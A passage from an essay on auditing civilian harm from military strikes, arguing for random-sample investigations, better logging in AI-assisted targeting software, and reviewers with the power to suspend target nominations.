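No army will pay for that, but an army could review every strike quickly and investigate a random sample thoroughly. Suppose staff at their desks review 1,000 strikes and find civilian harm in 20. Teams then visit the sites of 50 of the other 980, chosen at random, and find harm in five. This suggests that the desk staff missed about 98 cases and found about one in six. Because the sample is small, they could have missed from about 33 to 214, but even the low figure is more than they found. Fifty investigations on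 the scale of the Mosul one would still occupy 40 people for a year.

Access is the harder problem, because an army can't send teams to random addresses in enemy territory. It can telephone witnesses, buy satellite images and ask local groups and hospitals, as long as it chooses the strikes at random. A study of this problem, which the Civilian Protection Center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, suggested that a large war may require estimates of harm across whole areas instead of incident by incident. Such estimates would give a government a better total, but someone would still have to look at the lorry that was hit to discover that the software confuses pipes with rockets.

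Automated systems could at least keep better records. McNerney and colleagues found that the military's data on strikes could be incomplete and that units couldn't always reconstruct what they had done. Besides the inputs and outputs that Kwik wants logged, a targeting program can save what the analyst saw, how long she saw it, and which nominations she rejected. It should also save the date when someone last confirmed that the target was military. At Minab, that date would have been useful before the strike as well as after it. A rule against listing any target that nobody has checked in the past two years might have prevented the strike, and it wouldn't require AI.

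Good records and enough staff achieve little if reviewers can only write recommendations. American assessors have no power to stop a weapon or a program, unlike the Dutch committee that can order an intelligence service to end a hacking operation. An army could let reviewers suspend one kind of target nomination, such as every site with an entry as old as the school's, until someone had rechecked the entries. This would delay some attacks on real bases, and commanders would strongly object in the first week of a war. To use the power freely, reviewers would need to answer to someone other than the commander running the campaign. They would not need to publish their findings first. The Pentagon could have suspended the other sites with old entries on the day the school was hit, and still kept its report on Minab secret until after the elections.
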